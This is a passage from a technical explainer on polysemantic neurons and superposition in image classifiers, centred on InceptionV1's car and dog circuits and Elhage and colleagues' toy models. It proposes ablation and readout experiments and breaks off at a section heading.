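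Individual weights are also harder to interpret from here on. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them serves 25 pairs of meanings that can't be considered separately. Suppose one of the dog neurons in mixed4d also means "car" and connects to 4e:55, which has three meanings. The weight then covers six pairs. It might be positive because it passes on the car signal, even though it also makes some dogs look slightly like cats.

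### Whether the mixing is "deliberate"

Training makes many small changes to the weights, most of which reduce the error on the photographs. This process involves no planning, so "deliberate" could mean that the mixing was avoidable, or that it made the network better at classifying.

If the car neuron is pure, it is good evidence that the mixing was avoidable, because a network that can compute a clean car signal in mixed4c could copy it into one channel of mixed4d. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the channel could do. Olah and colleagues believe that sharing lets the network use fewer neurons for cars and keep the rest for more important tasks. On the podcast, Olah guessed more loosely that the network might be doing little work on cars at that point and storing the signal for later.

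Cars had their own neuron one layer earlier, which is a difficulty for both explanations. Mixed4d has 16 more channels than mixed4c, so it isn't short of room by comparison. Competition for its channels would have to be stronger, perhaps because telling dog breeds apart takes more of them. Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested that features with their own neuron are particularly important and common, and that less important or rarer features end up in superposition. For this to explain the car circuit, cars would have to matter less in mixed4d than in mixed4c, relative to the other features in each layer. That is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

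The car neuron's connections to the dog neurons could instead be left over from the start of training, when random weights connect it to every dog neuron. If later neurons ignore weak activity in the dog neurons, these connections do little harm on photographs of cars, so training would do little to remove them. This mixing of features would be avoidable, but the dog neurons wouldn't be storing the car signal. It is hard to tell from pictures of the weights whether training built a connection or left it in place.

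Olah and his later co-authors didn't treat the car circuit as conclusive evidence of superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume, Olah and colleagues wrote that they weren't aware of any earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network. They demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew the true features because they had made them up, but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks*, Olah said that superposition is hard to study directly in real models and called the evidence from large ones suggestive.

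### Measurements that would settle the claim

Three fairly small experiments on InceptionV1 would answer most of these questions.

| Measurement | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the connections from 4c:447 to the dog neurons | The network misclassifies more cars | Car classification barely changes |
| Fit a linear readout of cars from mixed4d | The readout relies on many dog neurons and beats every single channel | One channel does as well, or the dog neurons add nothing |
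| Test all 528 channels on photographs of cars and other things | No channel responds mainly to cars | A car neuron turns up |

An ablation would be the most informative test, because it tests what the connections do. In the example with three neurons, a car gives a readout of 0.5. Setting one of the car's three weights to zero reduces the sum from 1.5 to 1, and the readout falls to 0. Setting all three to zero also reduces the car's readout to 0, but it restores the readout for dog A beside a car from 0.5 to 1. So if the dog neurons in mixed4d store cars, cutting their connections from 4c:447 should make the network worse at recognizing cars and perhaps slightly better at recognizing dogs photographed next to cars. The effect in the real network would be less abrupt, since the signal is spread over more than three neurons.

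The experiment needs a control, because cutting any set of large weights may do some damage. The researcher should also cut connections of similar size from other mixed4c neurons to the same dog neurons, and compare how much each cut hurts performance on cars. It would also be worth cutting all the outputs of 4c:447. If even that made no difference, the network would be getting its information about cars from elsewhere.

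For the linear readout, the researcher would fit one weight for each of the 528 channels, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high at positions with a car and low elsewhere. A working readout would show little by itself, since later layers have to get their information about cars from the same channels. It would be more useful to compare it with the best single channel and with a readout fitted without the dog neurons. If leaving out the dog neurons makes no difference, they aren't needed to represent cars. The test photographs should include pairs of dogs, which produced the false car in the example.

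No known published study has ablated the car neuron's outputs, used a linear readout to detect cars from mixed4d, or searched that whole layer, though one may exist.

In 2025, Bozoukov used a form of ablation to trace a different circuit from mixed4b to mixed4d. He removed the activity most closely related to a learned direction in one layer, found the position in the next layer where the activations changed most, and identified the learned direction that best matched the activations there. He started with directions for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, which led to animal faces in mixed4c, then to fluffy white fur and legs of dogs in mixed4d. The same procedure could start from 4c:447 and a photograph of a car. If Olah and colleagues are right, one of the directions found in mixed4d should respond to cars and have much of its weight on dog neurons.

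## Different reasons why a neuron lacks a single label

The dog neurons in mixed4d are hard to label because the car signal seems to be spread across many of them. Neurons can be hard to describe with one word for other reasons, and each requires a different correction.

| Why one word doesn't fit | Example | Test | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features share the neuron | Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs on 4e:55 | Look for a common property that predicts new cases | A list joined by "or" |
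| The neuron responds to several facets of one thing | Dog heads facing left or right | Check whether later layers use all the facets in the same way | The name of the whole thing |
| Many objects have the part or combination that the neuron detects | Fur | Show the part without the object, or each property alone | The part, or the properties joined by "and" |
| People have no everyday word for the property | Boundaries between fine and coarse texture | Vary only that property in artificial images | A description or a new term |
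| One feature runs across many neurons | Cars in mixed4d | Compare a readout from many neurons with the best single neuron | A label on the direction |

A neuron can fit more than one row. For example, 4e:55 responds to cat faces and cat legs, which are arguably two facets of a cat, and also to cars.

The term "multifaceted" has more than one definition. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues use it for any neuron that responds to several different cases, and treat polysemantic neurons as a special case. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses it only for neurons that respond to different versions of one concept, such as red, green and sliced apples. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because a neuron for red, green and sliced apples has a good single label.

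### What the pictures of 4e:55 showed

*Feature Visualization* described 4e:55 in 2017 as responding to cats, foxes and cars. The 2020 list has cat legs instead of foxes, so such lists depend somewhat on who describes the pictures.

To reward differences between the pictures, the researchers computed a table for each one, with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

G[i, j] = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

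The sum runs over all positions, so an entry is large when the two channels are strongly active in the same places. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of pictures and subtracted the total from the score. A picture could therefore score highly only by activating the neuron differently from the others.

Olah and colleagues concluded that neuron 4e:55 wasn't responding to "some subtle shared feature". Images optimized to activate it, with a reward for differences between them, showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. If the neuron detected shininess, the optimizer could also have used a wet stone or a glass bottle, and the reward would have favoured that variety. Similarly, if it detected curvature, the images could have included cups and balls.

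An explainer by AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, makes the same argument about "sleekness". A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but according to the explainer, experiments on neurons like this one found responses only to cats and cars. ImageNet has categories for snakes and ferrets, so anyone could check this on photographs.

### Shared properties that the pictures could miss

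The reward for differences doesn't take position into account, because the table G sums over all positions. In a layer with only two channels, one for fur and one for metal, a picture of fur and a picture of metal have a similarity of 0, but two pictures with the same patch of fur in different corners have a similarity of 1. So the optimizer gains more by changing the material than by changing the layout.

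If 4e:55 detected a layout, such as two bright discs above a dark bar, the method might draw it as a cat's face in one picture and as headlights above a grille in another. The pictures would look unrelated even though the same layout produced both. This is less of a concern if the channels in the table respond to layouts, as many channels in later layers do.

The cat legs are the best evidence against a face-like layout as the neuron's single label, because they have neither discs nor a bar. The 2017 list did not include them, so "face-like front" would have been a reasonable label at the time. Even if the legs are counted, the neuron could have two meanings, face-like fronts and furry legs, instead of three. A grey drawing of two discs above a bar would quickly test whether the neuron responds to the layout.

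*Feature Visualization* warns that the method's pressure to make pictures different can also produce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes. If a neuron's cat pictures are recognizable partly by their eyes, those eyes may be artifacts. Photographs of cats that activate the neuron don't have this problem.

The set of pictures may also be too small to show everything that activates a neuron. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argue that earlier methods for showing a neuron's facets underestimate how many different things activate it, even in fairly early layers. A neuron may respond to snakes even if none appears in a handful of pictures, because the optimizer may not have found one.

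No experiment can exclude every shared property, because cat faces, car fronts and cat legs all share the trivial property of activating 4e:55. A shared property is useful as a label only if it is simpler than a list of those three things and predicts the neuron's responses to images that weren't used to devise it. The pictures are good evidence against shininess and curvature as labels, but much weaker evidence against a property that nobody has thought of.

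Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. The researchers named them "high-low frequency detectors", a label they could test with artificial images. Someone who listed the objects in the photographs that most activated these neurons might have called them polysemantic instead.

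The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes a less clear case, a neuron that responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments such as guitars. Both have regular lines across a smooth surface. If a plain grid also activated the neuron strongly, "regular lines across a smooth surface" would be a better label than "turtle shells or guitars".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, allows for concepts that have no natural human description. Its definition of a polysemantic neuron also includes a causal condition: two distinct concepts must both activate the neuron strongly, and changing those activations must affect the model's behaviour for both. Testing this for 4e:55 would mean suppressing the neuron on photographs of cats and of cars and checking whether the scores for each category change. This is a stricter test than looking at pictures,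 but it can't show that the two concepts are distinct, because suppressing a neuron that detects only shininess could also change both scores.

### Several facets of one thing

InceptionV1 has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other over three layers. The network then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

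One neuron responds to a dog head facing left or right, while 4e:55 responds to a cat's face, a car's front or a cat's leg. Both have the same logical form, an OR over several features, so the incoming weights alone can't show whether a neuron is multifaceted or polysemantic.

The outgoing weights are more informative. A later neuron for dogs can use the dog-head signal whichever way the dog faces. A later neuron for cats that uses 4e:55 needs another input to cancel the signal from cars, such as a negative weight from a wheel detector. Finding such weights would be evidence that the network treats cats and cars as separate things. It wouldn't exclude the possibility that 4e:55 detects a part that cats and cars share, because a neuron for one furry breed also needs other inputs to rule out other breeds, even though they all share fur.

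Facets can look very different. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied the output neurons of a network much like AlexNet, each of which gives the score for one category. For each category, they grouped about 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters based on the network's activations in a late layer. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimization from that blurred average instead of from noise.

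For the grocery store neuron, the method produced images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For the convertible neuron, it produced cars of different colours, seen from the front and the back. The method always returns ten facets because the researchers set the number to ten. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticize this kind of reliance on a fixed number of clusters.

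A neuron can respond to images that look different without being polysemantic. The grocery store neuron, for example, responds to both rows of apples and shop fronts, but its training labels put both in one category. A hidden neuron such as 4e:55 has no training labels, so a researcher has to judge whether the things it responds to belong together.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined hidden neurons, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each one most. They noticed no facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, a neuron's facets differed in pose and colour, and then in the number of objects. Eventually they were as different as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches. These larger differences make multifaceted neurons harder to distinguish from polysemantic ones in later layers.

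### Clusters don't show that features are unrelated

A recent attempt to measure polysemanticity runs into this difficulty. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each channel of the network ResNet-50. They described the patches with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and sorted them into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores for how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match ImageNet-style categories, and how clearly a phrase names each one.

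Later layers scored higher than earlier ones, and the researchers concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. But multifaceted neurons could produce the same trend. For example, "ball" is a good label for neuron 9 of mixed5a, which responds to several kinds of ball, but the neuron could still score highly on all three measures because footballs and golf balls look different, belong to different categories and have different names.

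The baseline for the separation score is also flawed. To test whether the clusters are better than chance, Gupta and Kumar compare the patches with randomly rotated copies of the same data, but rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, so the copies have the same clusters.

Their intervention is more convincing. They replaced the patch that most activated a neuron with another patch, and patches matching one of the neuron's clusters raised its activation significantly more than the controls did. The clusters therefore seem to contain things that cause the neuron to activate, but footballs and golf balls would also both activate a neuron that detects balls.

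People can disagree about which things are related. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies a neuron for airplanes and airports as monosemantic, but acknowledges that these could count as two concepts or as one, "aviation". It classifies a neuron for doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic, although both are food. Testing both neurons on new examples would help decide how to label them. If the airplane neuron does not respond to helicopters and control towers, "aviation" is too broad. If the doughnut neuron also responds to bread and apples, "food" may be a better label than a list.

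### Parts and combinations

When many objects share a part, a list of those objects makes a bad label. Neuron 143 of mixed4a, the fur detector that also responded to a spoon, is better labelled "fur-like texture" than "dog or spoon". The texture label covers both responses and also predicts a response to a fur coat.

Combinations of properties are harder to label, because a list of labels may not show whether the properties belong together. The method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) can give each neuron several labels, and drops labels that are too similar by CLIP's measure. For neuron 511 in the third layer of ResNet-50, the labels described parts of interiors, mostly in black and white.

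A neuron labelled both "interior" and "black-and-white" could need the two properties together, or it could respond to either one alone. Testing it with a colour photograph of a room and a black-and-white photograph of a zebra would help distinguish these cases. If the neuron needs both properties, each photograph should activate it less than a black-and-white room does. If either property is enough, both photographs should activate it strongly. Adding labels helps only if someone also works out whether to join them with "and" or "or".

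### Polysemanticity without superposition

Observing that a single neuron is polysemantic isn't enough to establish superposition, because superposition is a property of a whole layer.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only cats and cars:

n₁ = cat + car

n₂ = car

The neuron n₁ is polysemantic, but the layer has two neurons for two features. A later layer can compute n₁ − n₂ to recover the cat feature exactly, even when a car is also present.

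Now suppose that n₂ also responds to dogs, so that n₂ = dog + car. The layer then represents three features with two neurons, which is superposition. A cat next to a dog activates both neurons at 1, just as a car does. But n₁ is the same in both layers, so studying it alone can't tell them apart. For the same reason, 4e:55 is evidence of polysemanticity but can't by itself show superposition in mixed4e.

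If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features can't all have a neuron to themselves. Elhage and colleagues explain polysemanticity this way in their toy networks. Polysemanticity in real networks could have other causes, so it is safer to infer polysemanticity from an excess of features than the reverse.

### Composing features and overlapping them

A feature that runs across many neurons isn't necessarily in superposition either. In Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, the explanation uses coloured shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 possible objects. A network could represent them in at least three ways:

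- With 16 neurons, it can give each object its own neuron.
- With eight neurons, it can use one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square activates "green" and "square". This is a composed code.
- With four neurons that are either on or off, it can give each object one of the 16 possible patterns. This is an overlapping code.

The "green" neuron in the composed code responds to green circles, squares and triangles, but one word is enough to label it. In the overlapping code, each neuron is on for eight of the 16 objects, and those eight needn't have anything in common.

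The two codes also fail in different ways when several objects appear. In the composed code, a red circle with a blue square activates the same neurons as a red square with a blue circle, but the active neurons still show which colours and shapes are present. In the overlapping code, one object might have the pattern 1100 and another 0011. Together they give 1111, which is the pattern of a third object.

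Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Four on/off neurons have 16 possible states. Four features that can occur in any combination need all 16, so no states are left for a fifth. If only one object appears at a time, the same 16 states can represent 16 objects. Networks can mix the two strategies when some features rarely occur together. In one of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square. The patterns for different colours overlap, as do those for different shapes, but the network can still combine any colour with any shape.

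Mixed4d has no car neuron. If the layer represented a car by activating neurons for wheels, windows and paintwork, that would be composition, and each neuron could keep its label. The claim of superposition depends on the neurons mainly detecting something else, such as dogs. In that case, "car" should label the weighted combination that recovers the signal, and it should not be the only label for any neuron in that combination.

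### A neuron for circles and squares

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) claim to have found superposition in CLIP's vision encoder, which many vision-language models use to process images. They made 500 simple drawings, each with one to five objects, and varied 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 drawings that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared. They then looked for neurons whose counts were concentrated on a few features.

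Their main example is the 563rd neuron in the 16th block, which responds strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink. Its activation maps also showed a preference for red and a weak response to a drawing of only a triangle. The researchers call this "strong evidence" that the neuron encodes several concepts and so shows superposition.

Circles and squares are much more alike than cats and cars, since circles and squares are both simple, compact shapes that are as wide as they are tall. The neuron might respond to such shapes in general, and then it should also respond to pentagons and hexagons. Or it might respond to large areas of pink or red. If all the shapes have the same width and height, a square fills its whole bounding box, a circle fills about 79% of it and a triangle fills at most half. The lone triangle doesn't rule this out, because that drawing had none of the neuron's preferred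 colours either.

A better test would gradually turn a single pink circle into a square while keeping its area constant. If the activation stays high throughout, one property probably explains both responses. If it drops for the shapes in between, the neuron is more likely to have separate responses to circles and squares. Repeating the test in blue would show whether the response also depends on colour.

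Even two separate responses wouldn't establish superposition. Each block has 1,024 of these neurons, more than enough for each of the 16 features to have its own. The measured activations also come from the output of a linear layer, which has no ReLU or similar function to encourage features to align with single neurons. Features there could be spread across several neurons, as in the layer with n₁ and n₂, even if there were no more features than neurons.

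Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tried to link superposition to CLIP's mistakes. For each pair of features, they added up how strongly the 1,000 most selective neurons favoured either one. Pairs with higher totals tended to be closer together in CLIP's output and easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak. But the total doesn't measure whether two features share neurons, because 1,000 neurons that respond equally to circles and squares can get the same total as 500 that respond only to circles and 500 that respond only to squares.

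The encoder may well use superposition, since photographs contain far more than 16 features. But until someone tests this neuron with other shapes and colours, "pink or red areas, circles and squares in simple drawings" is a safer label.

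## Why a network shares neurons between unrelated features

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network uses the same neurons for cars and dogs because there are more useful features than neurons and most features are absent from most images. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to show when such sharing reduces errors. Other researchers have since described how a neuron can come to represent several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

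### The toy model

The network that Elhage and colleagues studied takes in a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. With probability S (the sparsity) a feature is absent and its number is 0. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

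x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W gives one feature's direction in the m-dimensional middle layer. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's column, adds a constant from b, and applies the ReLU. The diagonal entries of WᵀW therefore measure how strongly each feature contributes to its own output, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much features interfere with each other's outputs.

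Training minimizes the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A real classifier has no such numbers, but some features reduce its errors more than others. A floppy ear detector, for example, helps to tell dog breeds apart.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, however sparse the features are. Adding the ReLU makes the best solution depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the network with the ReLU on five features, with two dimensions in the middle. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

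### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose the five features are a car, a bird, a dog, a chair and a boat, with directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart in that order. A car at full strength sends 1 to its own output. It also sends cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to its neighbours, the bird and the boat, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the dog and the chair. A bias of −0.31 cancels the positive interference, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

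| Present at full strength | Car output | Bird output | Dog output | Chair output | Boat output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car and a bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car and a dog | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct output to 0.69. Longer directions can make up for this. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a car at full strength gives exactly 1 and no interference, but a car at half strength gives only 0.28, and a car below 0.31 gives 0. Trained networks end up with a compromise between the two, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

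The last row of the table shows a worse problem. The directions for the car and the dog add up to a vector that points exactly along the bird's direction, with a length of 0.62. The middle layer is then in the same state as for a faint bird, so no later computation can separate the two cases. This causes few errors if cars and dogs rarely appear together.

No arrangement of the five directions avoids overlap. In the pentagon, each direction's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, which makes 7.5 over all five. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on this total. The pentagon meets it exactly, so no other five directions of length 1 in a plane have less total squared overlap. A different arrangement can still change how the overlap is distributed, and in particular how much of it is negative. Elhage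 and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as its own squared strength divided by the total squared overlap on its direction, including its overlap with itself. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 1.5), so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension.

### When sharing lowers the loss

An even smaller case shows how sparsity and importance matter. Suppose a network has one dimension in which to store two features, each either present or absent. It can store only the more important feature and always report the other as absent. Or it can store them in opposite directions, so that h is 1 for the first, −1 for the second, and 0 for neither. The second method fails only when both features are present, because they cancel.

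If the features occur independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, dropping the second costs I₂p₂ on average, while sharing costs (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂. The second feature's probability cancels from the comparison, and sharing is better whenever

p₁ < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

If the first feature is dogs and the second is cars, we can set p₁ = 0.1, because about a tenth of ImageNet's categories are dogs. Sharing is then better as long as cars matter at least a ninth as much as dogs. The real threshold is probably lower, since a photograph chosen to show a dog rarely has a car in the same patch.

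The calculation leaves out the option of giving cars their own dimension and dropping another feature. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied how to divide a limited number of dimensions among many features. In their model, which replaces the ReLU with a quadratic function, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between can get fractions. Features get fractions only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A feature that is either present or absent meets this condition if it occurs less than about 21% of the time, and cars are well below that. Cars would then have lost their own neuron between mixed4c and mixed4d by dropping from the top group into the middle one.

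Elhage and colleagues found abrupt boundaries between dropping a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it a whole one. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of this work. The Redwood group added that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to a classifier.

The small example also shows why a poor linear readout of cars from mixed4d would not mean that the layer had lost the information about cars. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two equally common features share one dimension in opposite directions, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains about 99% if each feature is present 1% of the time.

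### Why there is so much room

A real layer has more room for features to share neurons than a two-dimensional example suggests. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions is a sum of m small products. About half of these are negative, so they mostly cancel, and the dot product's typical size is 1/√m. For the 528 channels of mixed4d, that is about 0.04, so two random directions are typically within about 2.5° of a right angle.

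Large overlaps also become rare quickly as the number of dimensions, m, grows. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2), so at least exp(mε²/4) directions can fit with no pair overlapping by more than ε. With 528 dimensions and an ε of 0.3, which is about the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon, that is more than 140,000 directions.

A layer can't use all its features at once, because interference adds up. If 100 random features are active at full strength in 528 dimensions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about 0.44 in either direction, nearly half the strength of a real signal. The limit therefore depends mainly on how many features are active together. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k².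 A search for the sparsest set of features that explains the activations needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors, but one layer of a network can't run such a search. Elhage and colleagues add that if a fixed fraction of the features is active on average, the number that fits grows only in proportion to the width.

### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only stored features and read them back, but a classifier also has to compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues tested whether shared neurons can do this by training networks to output the absolute value of every input feature. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the middle layer had a ReLU, as in InceptionV1.

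The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it without sharing neurons takes two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons can handle 20 features. In the experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons mixed features slightly. At 3%, a small number mixed features heavily and handled the less important ones. At 0.1%, all the neurons mixed features heavily.

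Some neurons represented two features with very unequal weights. Suppose a neuron computes n = ReLU(2a − ½b) and passes ½n to the output for a and 2n to the output for b. If a is 1 and b is 0, then n = 2, so the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. If a is 0 and b is −1, then n = 0.5, so the output for b is correctly 1, and the output for a is 0.25 instead of 0. Another neuron, active when a is positive, corrects the larger error by inhibiting the output for b strongly enough to push it below zero, where the ReLU sets it to 0.

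Olah describes the dog neurons in mixed4d similarly, with dogs in place of a and a small car signal in place of b. If InceptionV1 works the same way, a car detector in mixed4e should have large positive weights from the dog neurons that carry the car signal and large negative weights from other dog neurons that don't. Someone could check this in the published weights. The photographs that most activate such a dog neuron would also all be of dogs, because cars activate it only weakly. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their own networks, where a neuron's strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature and its weaker ones from several.

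A network needs more dimensions to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit on features that are either true or false. The number of dimensions needed to store these features grows with the logarithm of the number of features, but a network of fixed depth that can compute any task in certain families can produce at most about m²/log m of them from a layer of width m. That limit is still far above m, so it doesn't rule out superposition in mixed4d, but it does make 140,000 an unrealistic estimate of how many features the layer computes.

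### From the toy model to mixed4d

The toy model receives independent features as its input, while InceptionV1 has to build its features from pixels. InceptionV1 is also trained to classify images, and none of its layers has to reconstruct the layer before it, so it could discard a feature that the toy model would have to keep.

Sparsity also works differently in a convolutional network, because the calculation repeats at each of the 196 positions in a 14 by 14 grid. ImageNet has about ten categories of car. If cars appear in 1% of photographs and cover a tenth of the positions in those photographs, the car feature is active at only 0.1% of positions. At that level, every neuron in the absolute value experiment was highly mixed, but the car neuron in mixed4c, which is active just as rarely, seems to be pure. So rarity alone can't explain whether a neuron is mixed, and importance or the accidents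 of training must also play a part.

The pentagon geometry doesn't carry over directly either, because it relies on directions that point away from each other, and activations in mixed4d can't be negative. The activity patterns of two features there can be at most at right angles. To separate features that overlap, the next layer needs negative weights, as in the earlier example with three dog neurons. Many features can still fit with little overlap if each uses only a few channels. Two features that each use ten of the 528 channels, chosen at random, share on average less than one fifth of a channel.

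Elhage and colleagues studied a version of their toy model with a ReLU in the middle layer, and some of its neurons responded to one feature while others responded to several. For the diagrams of ten features in five neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. InceptionV1 comes from a single long training run, which may well have stopped at a worse arrangement.

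### Sharing by accident

One neuron can come to encode several features even when a network has more than enough neurons, as Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Some definitions exclude it by treating a shortage of neurons as the only cause. For example, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define polysemanticity as one neuron encoding several features "to accommodate the model's limited number of neurons".

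Their network resembles the toy model, but training also penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the activations (L1 regularization). The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while learning enlarges them in proportion to their size. Only the weight that starts out largest therefore remains, and the feature ends up on a single neuron. The probability that two features have their largest starting weights on the same one of m neurons is 1/m. In half of these cases, the two weights have opposite signs, so neither feature interferes with the other's output and training does not separate them.

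With n features and m neurons in the layer, this leaves about n²/(4m) mixed neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks in this range closely matched the prediction. However, only one feature was active at a time. If two features that shared a neuron sometimes occurred together, they would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them.

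This mechanism doesn't fit the car circuit very well. It gives the two features weights of opposite sign, and a dog neuron with a negative weight for cars carries little or none of the car signal. The penalty also concentrates each feature on one neuron, while the car signal apparently goes to several. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the penalty isn't essential. A chance collision perhaps explains 4e:55, the neuron for cats and cars, better than it explains the dog neurons.

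*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives another reason to think that the course of training matters. It compares small networks trained with L1 regularization to networks trained without it whose biases start out negative, which makes their neurons harder to activate at first. Starting with negative biases produced neurons about as pure as the best result with regularization, and a slightly lower loss. If the same change gave InceptionV1 a car neuron in mixed4d without reducing the network's accuracy, that would be good evidence that the mixing wasn't needed.

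### Noise and spare copies

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions the further hypothesis that noise during training leads to redundancy. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step, so a feature represented by only one neuron is lost whenever that neuron is dropped. Copying the feature across several neurons makes this loss less likely. Those neurons also have to represent other features, so each ends up representing a mixture.

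A car signal spread over several dog neurons is consistent with training under noise such as dropout. But Szegedy and colleagues used dropout only just before the final scores and inside the extra classifiers, so it never acted directly on the channels of mixed4d. Other sources of noise remain possible.

An ablation could help distinguish redundancy from superposition. If the dog neurons carry spare copies of the car signal, cutting the connection from the car neuron to any one of them should make almost no difference. If a later neuron can only tell a car from a dog by summing all of them, as in the example with three neurons, each cut should weaken its response to cars.

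### Features that occur together

Wheels and windscreens often appear together, and the toy model treats such features differently from cars and dogs. When Elhage and colleagues made features always appear in pairs, the network put the members of each pair at right angles if it had the space and side by side if it didn't. Neighbouring features can be active together without causing errors, as in the pentagon, where a car and a bird together give the correct outputs of 1 and 1. With still less space, the network merged a pair a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2.

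Merging features that often appear together would produce a neuron for wheels and windscreens, which a person might well call a car detector, but not one for cars and dogs, which seldom appear in the same image patch. In the toy model, features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions, which lets the ReLU remove the interference between them.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network Bozoukov used to find his learned directions, also learns mixed directions when features often occur together, whether or not those features are correlated. Two features that are each present 90% of the time will often coincide even if they are independent. If a learned direction responds to both wheels and windscreens, the autoencoder may therefore have introduced the mixing.

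Overlap between related features can also carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, with heads and tails at opposite ends of a separate axis. The overlaps within each group reflect how its members are related, which Ivanov and colleagues call "structural interference". They use "incidental interference" for the packing together of unrelated features that rarely coincide, as cars and dogs would be. Incidental interference differs from incidental polysemanticity, which doesn't depend on a lack of space. Dog heads seen from neighbouring angles would probably be a case of structural interference, and a method that split them into unrelated directions would lose the order of the angles.

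Ivanov and colleagues find such groups using the matrix F = WWᵀ, where W lists the feature directions. F doesn't depend on how the features are numbered. In the example, F has a value of 3/2 for every direction in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis for the coin, so it separates the two games. They proved that in the toy model, once the features have used up all the available space, each one lies entirely within one such group. The pentagon's five features form a single group, with a value of 5/2 in every direction. The proof needs W, which nobody has for mixed4d.

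### Regions instead of directions

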